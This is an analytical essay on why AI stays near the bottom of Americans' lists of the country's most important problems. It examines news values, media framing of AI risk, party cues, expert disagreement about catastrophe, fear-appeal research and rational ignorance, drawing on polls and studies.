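The fewest people named the war or an economic problem in February and July, and fewer than 0.5% named technology in either month. Technology reached 1% in April, when mentions of the war peaked, and in August, when mentions of economic problems peaked. If other news were crowding out AI, we would expect the opposite. The shares for technology are too small for the pattern to mean much, but they give no sign that attention to AI rises when other concerns fade. February wasn't quiet in every way, since 20% of Americans named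 immigration.

AI would gain little attention if competing problems disappeared. If the war ended and the people who named it in October chose other problems in the same proportions as everyone else, technology's share would grow from 1% to 1.03%. If government, inflation, the economy and immigration disappeared as well, it would still be only about 2%.

That calculation may underestimate AI, because people who put prices first might be especially likely to put AI second. The other 2026 polls give a rough upper limit. In Cygnal's poll, 1% said AI was the main influence on their vote, and in The Argument's, 6% put it among their top two issues. If those polls were comparable, about 5% of voters would have AI in second place, and removing every other first choice would raise AI from 1% to 6%. That would be a large gain, but AI would still be far below inflation's current level.

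The biggest issues also leave room for others. When Pew asked voters in July which one issue they wanted candidates to discuss, Daniller and colleagues found that 58% named the economy, government ethics, immigration, health care, foreign policy or Trump. The other 42% gave a less common answer or none, yet fewer than 4% of voters named AI.

People can turn their attention to a new problem even when they already have many others to worry about, as they did with the war. Almost nobody named the Middle East in February, but 5% did in March and 8% in April, while the share naming immigration fell from 20% to 14% and then 11%. Competition can explain why AI ranks below the war and the cost of living, but not why AI has stayed at about 1% after four years of chatbots when the war reached 5% within weeks of starting.

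## How news organisations choose and frame AI stories

A war is plainly a public problem from its first day in the news, but much AI news concerns products, investments and share prices. AI could therefore get plenty of coverage without people coming to expect politicians to deal with it. Whether that has happened depends on which AI stories journalists choose and how they frame them, meaning which aspects they emphasise.

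### Why a product launch is easier to report

In 1965 the Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge asked why some foreign events become news and others don't. They examined how four Norwegian newspapers had covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, and proposed twelve factors, now known as news values, that make journalists more likely to pick an event. Journalists are more likely to pick events that are large, clear, unexpected, bad, or connected with powerful people. They also favour events that unfold at the pace of the newspaper's publication, a factor Galtung and Ruge called frequency. A murder happens quickly enough to fit between one morning's paper and the next, but a dam takes years to build, so the press reports only its inauguration.

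Galtung and Ruge thought an event could make up for weakness on one factor with strength on others. Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill tested their list of factors on three British newspapers in a 2001 study. Many of the stories they found weren't about events, and some were close to free advertising. Harcup and O'Neill's own list included celebrities, entertainment and good news, and in 2017 they added conflict, pictures and video, and how likely people are to share a story.

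Suppose an editor has to choose between a story about the launch of a new AI model and one about the steady rise in the share of Anthropic's code that AI writes.

| News value | Launch of a model | Rise in AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Happens on one day | Takes more than a year |
| Clarity | A product with a name and a price | A percentage that needs explaining |
| Surprise | Some, if the company kept it secret | Little, since each month resembles the last |
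| Powerful people | A famous chief executive presents it | Nobody in particular |
| Pictures | A demonstration video | A line on a graph |
| Bad news | Rarely | Perhaps, but the harm is a forecast |
| Size | Usually modest | Possibly enormous |

The rise in AI-written code is more newsworthy than a launch only for its size and perhaps as bad news, and a reporter has to argue for both. The launch is also easier to cover, because the company supplies the date, the facts and someone to quote. Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* compares AI coverage to the shockwave after a bomb, because the coverage follows an announcement. Everything-PR's *6 PR People for Every Journalist* (2026) reports that the ratio was 3.2 to one in 2004, and cites a count of more than 2,300 journalism job cuts in the first half of 2026. Everything-PR is a trade site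 for publicists and may favour that comparison, but reporters with less time do have more reason to use what companies send them.

A slow trend can still make the news if someone turns it into an event. The 2023 statement on AI risk did this because it warned of human extinction and had famous signatories. News organisations therefore do report warnings of catastrophe, but they favour a dramatic warning over the gradual evidence that might persuade someone to believe it.

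### What AI news is about

Critics of AI coverage often start from a study that is now old. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* adds that 33% of the sources journalists used came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

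The sources quoted in an AI story affect its tone. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Of all 208 articles, 90% focused on the present. Five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

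ChatGPT then changed the amount of coverage more than its subject. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025) gathered 293,729 mainstream articles from January 2022 to July 2025 for two European Union bodies. Monthly volume grew twelvefold by June 2023. Positive articles outnumbered negative ones throughout, and fewer than 30% were negative. Software grouped the articles from eleven peak months into 57 topics. Most were launches, investments and company news, and none was about extinction or losing control of AI. This evidence is weaker because the English search terms were phrases such as "generative AI" and "large language model", which could have missed a story headlined "AI could wipe out humanity".

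*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives a better estimate of how much AI coverage concerns catastrophe. It covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, of which 16,312 reported some harm. Its percentages are shares of those 16,312 articles, so multiplying them by about 0.38 (16,312 ÷ 42,853) gives rough shares of all the AI articles. One article can count under several headings.

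| Harm | Share of articles reporting a harm | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, including lost jobs | 25.3% | 9.6% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% | 7.0% |
| Privacy | 13.6% | 5.2% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% | 4.9% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environment | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Roughly one AI article in 36 raised the possibility that AI threatens humanity, while about one in ten mentioned economic harm. An OpenAI model categorised the harms, and in a sample that the researchers checked, it put about 15% of them in a plainly wrong category. The researchers couldn't collect most articles behind paywalls, which probably excluded much business journalism.

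These shares differ modestly by political leaning. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about harms, and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. They differed more in how they wrote about safety. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, found that left-leaning American outlets tended to discuss chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones tended to discuss AI annihilating humankind.

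The most recent figures come from CARMA, which monitors the media for corporate clients. Its *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that 57% of 12,000 articles from 2025 were positive, with optimism peaking around launches, conferences and investments. Chief executives made up 43% of the leading commentators. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, analysed another 6,006 articles from January to June 2026 for the firm. Positive coverage fell to 47% and negative coverage rose from 13% to 28%, though some of the change may be because the newer sample covers more countries.

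Among the objections to AI in the 2026 articles, "ethical concerns" made up 32%, job losses 13%, monopoly power 9%, and military use and privacy 8% each. Catastrophe had no category of its own. The eleven categories add up to 98%, so catastrophe was either a tiny share or part of "ethical concerns". CARMA also tracked a narrative of AI as an existential threat, but it wasn't among the year's top four, which were AI as a productivity miracle, as something that needs guardrails, as a trusted partner and as an arms race. This coverage came before the Hugging Face break-in in July and the warnings of the autumn, which may have changed the proportions.

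### The charge that journalists dismissed the danger

At the end of 2024, in *The media reckons with AGI*, Shakeel Hashim accused journalists of repeating, in covering AGI, a mistake they had made with climate change. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made climate change was real and imminent. For decades afterwards, Hashim argues, reporters gave doubters equal standing with the scientific consensus, which led the public and politicians to take the problem less seriously.

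Hashim saw the same failure in the treatment of artificial general intelligence. Most journalists, he wrote, dismissed imminent human-level AI as a marketing stunt, a suspicion that some of their readers share. But people at the companies sincerely expected to build it, and independent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio agreed that it might come soon. Hashim accepted that they could be wrong, but argued that reporters should investigate the possibility that they were right, including how the police and armies would use such systems and whether governments are doing enough to prevent a disaster.

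Some evidence supports his account. Vicsek and colleagues found that the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared in the 2021–22 articles they studied, and that journalists who used them tended to criticise them as hype. However, an earlier study by Fast and Horvitz, cited in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), documented growing concern about losing control of AI in 30 years of *New York Times* coverage.

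The comparison with climate change supports Hashim's argument less than it seems to. We can't test whether better reporting in the 1990s would have raised public concern. In the early 2020s, when by his account newsrooms had begun to cover climate change properly, Gallup still usually found that only a few percent of Americans named the environment as the country's top problem. Good journalism may have influenced laws and companies, but it didn't bring climate change near the top of that list.

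Hashim also estimated, around the same time, that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and about 100 part-time. The European count averages about 6,800 mainstream articles a month on generative AI alone. If Hashim's 120 reporters had written them all, each would have filed almost two a day. Most AI stories must therefore come from business reporters, news agencies and generalists, who have little time to judge whether a company's claim about human-level AI is serious.

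Both his complaint and his estimate are now dated. Nobody seems to have published a newer count, but general news outlets now have specialist AI reporters, and by January 2026 Transformer, the AI publication Hashim edits, was running articles by several writers. In November Axios gave prominent coverage to employees' fears about unreleased models. It is hard to argue that the press as a whole refuses to discuss the danger, though some columnists still call it a fantasy. Hashim also has a professional interest in the remedy, as grants director of Tarbell, which funds AI journalism.

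### The charge that they overplay it

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes the opposite complaint. It describes a flood of doomsday headlines in 2023, including a *TIME* cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY", and attributes them to the attention such stories attract. A *Guardian* journalist said that his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as the companion article on best-case scenarios. An essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. The article also faults reporters for repeating warnings without mentioning the movements and wealthy donors who promote them.

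Morris also cites coverage of the 2023 extinction statement as an example of exaggeration. Some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, but headlines suggested that credible experts thought extinction might be near.

These examples show that some frightening stories did well, but editors don't publish frightening and cheerful stories at random. A 2023 study by Claire Robertson and colleagues provides better evidence. It analysed tests in which the website Upworthy showed different readers different headlines for the same story. Each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by about 2.3%. Bad news does attract readers, but an effect this small can't explain a fivefold difference between two articles.

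Freethink also cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. This figure is much lower than CARMA's 57% partly because the analyses measured different things. A headline about a large investment, for example, can be positive in tone without describing a helpful use. Early 2023 was also an unusual period, and headlines are often more alarming than the articles beneath them.

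Catastrophe could make up a larger share of the AI coverage people read than of the coverage journalists write. If 2.8% of AI articles mention it and each gets five times as many readers as other AI articles, those articles would account for about one in eight readings of AI stories.

To decide between Hashim and Freethink, researchers would need to include paywalled articles in their sample, weight each article by its number of readers, and record how the journalist treats a warning. If Hashim is right, most articles that mention human-level AI should dismiss it, whereas if Freethink is right, many should repeat the warning without asking who is making it or whether other experts agree. The answer may differ by year, with more dismissal in 2021 and more alarm in 2023. Even a perfect count couldn't show how much coverage the danger deserves, because one article in 36 will seem far too few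 to a reader who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and too many to one who puts it at one in a million.

### Full technology pages, few public problems

Research on agenda-setting suggests that heavy coverage of an issue should lead people to consider it more important. But a story about a product launch may not present AI as a public issue at all. Brennen argued that British coverage treated AI mostly as a private commercial matter, which left little role for public action.

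Denise might see three AI stories in one evening and learn more about AI without gaining a reason to name it as a public problem. They could be about a new phone assistant, a chipmaker's shares and an insurer that is replacing its claims staff with AI. She could buy the assistant, and the shares would affect her, if at all, through her pension fund. The insurer's story is about a public problem, but if Gallup rang that night, she would probably call that problem "jobs" rather than AI.

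Under Zhu's model of competing issues, if AI received 5% of news coverage, it could receive 5% of public concern. But only 38% of the articles that Allaham and colleagues collected reported a harm. If only those stories can persuade anyone that AI is a problem, AI effectively has 1.9% of the coverage, and its share of concern should be about 2%, much closer to Gallup's 1%. Articles about a threat to humanity would make up just 0.14% of all news. The 5% is a hypothetical figure, so this calculation shows only that framing could make a large difference.

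The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted by Freethink, thinks excellent technology reporting exists but tends to appear in specialist publications for people who already follow the subject. Some general coverage presents AI's arrival as unavoidable and only its course as uncertain. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study that found this framing in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023, even though these newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Readers who accept that AI's arrival is unavoidable have less to ask of political candidates.

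Some coverage treats AI as a political issue. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) found that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* attributed responsibility for generative AI's ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. According to Sanchis, coverage worldwide also shifted in the first half of 2026 from what AI could do to who should control it. If framing were the main obstacle to public attention, more people should have begun to name AI as a problem, but Gallup's figure for technology stayed close to zero. However, American coverage may have changed less than the global sample, or readers may need longer than half a year to respond.

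## Party silence, expert disagreement and powerlessness

People can follow AI news and believe the warnings but still rank other issues higher. They may never have heard a politician they trust call AI a priority, or they may be waiting for the experts to agree. They may also see nothing useful they can do about AI, and so little point in studying it. If reasons like these keep AI low on people's list of priorities, vivid messages and better reporting will do little to raise it.

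### Cues from the parties

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller described how people form opinions on subjects they haven't studied. They receive messages from politicians and other prominent figures, which political scientists call elite cues, and those who follow politics closely receive more of them. If people can tell which side a message comes from, they accept it when it fits their existing loyalties. When a pollster asks for their opinion, they answer from whatever comes to mind first. If party leaders seldom treat advanced AI as a priority, people have few messages about it to recall when Gallup asks them to name a problem.

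Much of the evidence comes from climate change. In a 2012 paper, *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle and two colleagues analysed what changed Americans' concern about it between 2002 and 2010. Cues from political leaders and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Scientific information had very little effect, and extreme weather had none. According to The Journalist's Resource, the two strongest influences were statements by Democrats in Congress, which raised concern, and Republican roll-call votes, which lowered it. The analysis explained nearly 80% of the variation in concern, State of the Planet (2012) reports.

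Carmichael and Brulle's *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* extended the period to 2013 and reached similar conclusions, although it found that weather had some influence. News coverage also mattered, but it depended largely on the same leaders and economic conditions. If AI coverage works the same way, politicians' choices about what to discuss explain some of what looks like newsroom habit.

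These studies can't fully separate politicians' effect on public concern from their response to it, since members of Congress also talk about what already worries their voters. The studies also measure how concerned people are, not how high they rank an issue, and Americans are already concerned about AI.

Illegal drugs are a better example of a problem changing rank. On 5 September 1989 President George H. W. Bush held up a bag of crack cocaine in a televised address. In a *New York Times*/CBS News poll that month, 64% of Americans named drugs as the country's most important problem. News organisations were also covering drugs heavily, so the speech doesn't fully explain the result, but the case suggests that a president can help make a problem the public's top concern. No president has made a comparable effort to warn the public about advanced AI.

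### An issue without an owner

Neither American party has persuaded many voters that it has the right policy on AI. In July 2026, Daniller and colleagues asked 3,554 adults which party they agreed with on twelve subjects. Five of them are in this table:

| Policy area | Agree with Democrats | Agree with Republicans | Agree with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 22% | 23% | 51% |
| Budget deficit | 33% | 31% | 33% |
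| Economy | 37% | 36% | 25% |
| Crime | 29% | 43% | 25% |
| Environment and climate | 44% | 30% | 24% |

AI is the only one of the twelve issues on which a majority agreed with neither party. AP-NORC's September poll used a different question and found a similar but weaker result. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI.

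"Silence" is therefore a slight exaggeration. Trump has a record on AI that people can judge, and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after campaigning against data centres. But most voters don't see a party whose position on AI they share.

Party silence could be both a cause and a result of AI's low rank among voters' concerns. Congressional staff think voters care little about AI, so members of Congress have little reason to take a position on it, and voters then hear little that would make them care more.

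Climate change is harder for this explanation to account for, because the parties' positions on it are very clear. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supported more US climate policy in March 2026, and that the gap has never been below 51 points in the ten years that Pew has asked. Yet in September only 1% of Americans named the environment, pollution or climate change to Gallup, the same share as for technology. Democratic and Republican cues cancelling out in the national figure would not explain this, because even if everyone who gave that answer were a Democrat, and Democrats made up only half the country, just 2% of Democrats would have named it.

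People also name problems that they don't expect either party to solve. Gallup often asks which party could better handle the problem a person has just named. In September 2025, 21% saw no difference between the parties, gave another answer or had no opinion. In August 1979, when inflation and energy were the main worries, 50% gave one of those answers. A lack of prompting from leaders may still make people less likely to name an issue, as the drugs case suggests, but a party can take up an issue for decades without its own voters putting it first.

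### How far the experts disagree

A second reason to leave AI low on the list is that Denise can't assess the technical arguments herself. She has to rely on experts, and the experts give very different odds. Three surveys show the spread, with the newest first:

| Survey | Outcome | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | Median of 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
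| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | AI's dangerous capabilities cause, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | Mean of 21.5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any date | Median of 5%, mean of 16.2% |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the definitions, and one person could hold both views without contradiction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds, letting them read each other's reasoning and revise their ratings. Their 21.5% estimate includes events that kill nobody but cost a great deal of money. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses a far stricter definition, and its median expert gave only 1% for 2030, even if AI advances rapidly.

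But some of the disagreement is real. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The extinction figures in the table come from the 1,321 who answered that version of the question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The mean is three times the median, which suggests that a minority gave very high odds. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8% to 51.4% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as extinction.

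Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey and connected it with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Critics of the movement say this focus distracts from present harms, but that doesn't by itself show that the researchers' answers were wrong. A stronger worry is that most of the invited researchers didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the danger. The survey is also old for the field. AI Impacts, the group behind it, ran it again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

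More discussion may not resolve the disagreement over AI risk. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%. Among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, the median was about 0.4%. The two groups had months to argue and financial incentives to persuade each other, but their estimates hardly converged.

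Experts and the public also disagree about AI, and not only about its risks. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, a study for the journal *AI & Society*, asked academic AI experts and ordinary people about many possible AI developments over the next decade. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a similar gap in optimism, with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expecting AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

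Yet the experts in the Institute's next survey were also more likely than the public to expect a disaster. They gave a median chance of 62% that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 35% among the public. If Denise adopted the typical expert's views, she would become more hopeful about AI and more convinced that it will do serious harm.

### Whether it makes sense to wait

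Disagreement among experts is a good reason to wait only if they are likely to settle it in time and delay would do little harm. Neither condition clearly holds for advanced AI. The technology has tended to advance faster than experts expected. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

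The case for waiting is stronger if smaller disasters come first. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, a view close to Matthew Barnett's. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Someone who trusts governments to react like this can leave the problem to them for now, as long as the first warning isn't itself the catastrophe.

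Denise can also use the experts' numbers to justify ranking AI low now, without waiting. The median expert gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. Her own chance of dying in one would then be at least 0.1% or 0.5%, respectively. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, which gives her roughly a 0.3% chance of dying in a crash over the same period. She probably wears a seat belt, but she wouldn't think to name road deaths as the country's most important problem, and Gallup's table has no category for them.

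That comparison leaves out most of what worries the experts. The phrase "at least" includes the possibility that a catastrophe kills everyone, while a year's road deaths don't end a civilisation. The comparison gives Denise a reason to rank AI low only if she is thinking about her own safety.

Uncertainty also can't explain why people who already believe AI is dangerous give the issue low priority, since they are hardly waiting for experts to confirm their belief. Most voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely still left AI out of their top two issues.

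Experts also disagree about which danger matters most. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to pick the three most worrying of 24 AI risks, only 26.8% included the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have been picked by about 12.5%. People who hear about bioweapons one week and fake videos the next may never come to see these dangers as a single problem called "AI", even if each one worries them.

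### Fear with nothing to do about it

The communication researcher Kim Witte published the best-known account of what people do with a frightening message in 1992. She called it the extended parallel process model, and it has people make two judgements in order:

1. **Threat.** They judge how serious the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message.
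2. **Efficacy.** If the threat seems large, they ask whether any response would work and whether they could carry it out.

Frightened people try to control the danger if they see a workable response. A smoker, for example, tries to quit if she believes that quitting would help and that she can manage it. Those who see no workable response try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or getting angry with whoever raised it.

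Denise accepts that advanced AI is dangerous, but she can't inspect an unreleased model, and giving up her chatbot wouldn't reduce the danger. According to Witte's model, her powerlessness should lead her to stop thinking about AI, and more frightening news should make her avoid the subject more.

Many experts share the view that an individual member of the public can do little about the risks of AI. Saeri and colleagues found that their panel judged AI users and other members of the public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and gave them at most moderate responsibility for addressing those risks. One panellist wrote that the people affected "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The panel assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI.

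Pollsters seldom ask whether people think they can influence how companies develop advanced AI. In a 2024 Pew survey, a majority said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their own lives, but that is a much narrower question. Behaviour is more informative. Residents who had a data centre on the ballot voted against it by large margins, as Witte would expect, since a vote can stop a building. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups also found a response to the threat to their jobs, but it was retraining, which does not change the technology.

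The weakest part of the model is its prediction that fear backfires. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages. The messages worked better when they included something people could do, but on average they had some effect even without it. The researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. Most of these studies concerned health, where people can usually do something about the threat even if the message doesn't mention it, so the result may be too optimistic for AI.

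The polls also don't show the signs we would expect if frightened people were avoiding the subject. Nearly three-quarters of Americans admit to concern about a threat to human survival, when avoidance should lead many to deny being worried. The voters who expected extinction should also have been less likely than others to rank AI high, but they appear to have been about equally likely to do so, though rounding makes that comparison very imprecise.

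Feeling helpless also doesn't stop people from naming other problems. Denise has no more say over the war with Iran than over OpenAI, but in Gallup's September table 7% of people named the war and 30% named the government. Powerlessness is a plausible reason why so few people write to Congress about AI, but a poor explanation for what they tell a pollster, because answering takes little effort and nobody expects them to fix the problem they name.

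### The cost of being informed

Anthony Downs, who later described the issue-attention cycle, gave another reason for inattention in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Learning about politics takes time, and a single vote almost never decides an election, so for most people it doesn't pay. This is known as rational ignorance. A simple version of the calculation is

gain from learning = (p × d × B) − C

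Here p is the chance that one vote decides the election, d is the chance that learning more changes the vote, B is how much the voter gains from the better result, and C is the time and effort that learning takes.

Suppose Denise has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election and a one in ten chance of changing her mind if she reads up on AI. Suppose also that good AI policy would be worth $1 million to her. The expected benefit of reading up is one cent. If it takes her 20 hours and she values her time at $20 an hour, she gives up $400 worth of time.

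The result depends heavily on whose benefit the voter counts. If she cares about other people, and good policy is worth only $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans, B becomes $340 billion and the expected benefit is $3,400. Reading up on AI is then well worth her time, at least if the winning candidate would change the policy. Selfish voters therefore have the best reason to stay ignorant, and Downs's argument is weakest for dangers that threaten everyone.

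Rational ignorance applies to every national issue, since one vote has as little influence on inflation as on AI. But Denise learns about prices each time she shops, while she would have to seek out the basics of AI safety. That difference in effort can help explain why AI ranks below prices. It is less useful for explaining why AI ranks below the war with Iran, which is also complicated and far from her daily life. And she doesn't need to understand AI in detail to name it as a problem, just as people name inflation without knowing how central banks set interest rates.

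### An ordinary place near the bottom

AI's position may be normal, though all these explanations assume it is strange. Gallup has asked Americans about global warming since 1989, and in March 2026, 44% worried about it "a great deal" and another 22% "a fair amount", according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026). The share worried "a great deal" has been higher in only two years. After more than three decades of warnings, two-thirds of Americans are worried about global warming, but only about one in a hundred calls the environment the top problem.

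Other familiar issues show the same gap. In April 2026 Pew Research Center asked which problems were "very big", and Gallup asked its open question in the same month:

| Problem | "A very big problem" (Pew) | Most important problem (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 66% | 11% |
| Federal budget deficit | 64% | 2% |
| Drug addiction | 55% | under 0.5% |
| Gun violence | 49% | under 0.5% |
| Violent crime | 47% | 2% |
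| Climate change | 39% | 1% |

Of the 48 named categories in Gallup's September table, 30 were at 1% or lower, including technology, education, abortion, terrorism, crime and unemployment. Few people would say that Americans ignore abortion. Most issues, including very serious ones, are near zero on this measure most of the time, so it is not unusual for a new issue to start there and stay there for four years.

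That leaves part of the puzzle unsolved, because public concern about some issues does rise. In October 2007, 22% of Americans named an economic problem. The share rose to 49% by February 2008 and 86% by February 2009, as people lost their jobs and homes in the financial crisis. By July 2020 it had fallen to 9%, even though unemployment was above 10%, because attention had shifted to the pandemic and protests over race. When inflation returned, the share climbed to 46% in October 2022.

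Hardship that people experience directly can evidently draw public attention to an issue very quickly, unless something more pressing is happening. Most people have not experienced such hardship from climate change, because floods and fires, though terribly damaging, hit only a small part of the country at a time.

Immigration became a top concern for different reasons. In February 2024, 28% of Americans told Gallup it was the country's most important problem, more than named any other, though most of them lived far from the border. Republican leaders had campaigned on it for years, border crossings were very high, and the news showed pictures of people crossing. Like the drug scare of 1989, this suggests that an issue can become a top concern without directly affecting most people if leaders press it hard and have something visible to point to.

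Leaders also spoke up for climate change, but it stayed near the bottom. Perhaps they seldom put it ahead of health care or jobs, or perhaps they had no event as simple as a crowd at a border. Either way, the comparison gives AI campaigners little reason to think a party's support would be enough.

Attention to AI could still follow the economy's path instead of the climate's. The experts who gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 also gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it came, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a one in six chance within about five years. But their definition includes an event that kills 50 people, and disasters of that size often leave the news within weeks.
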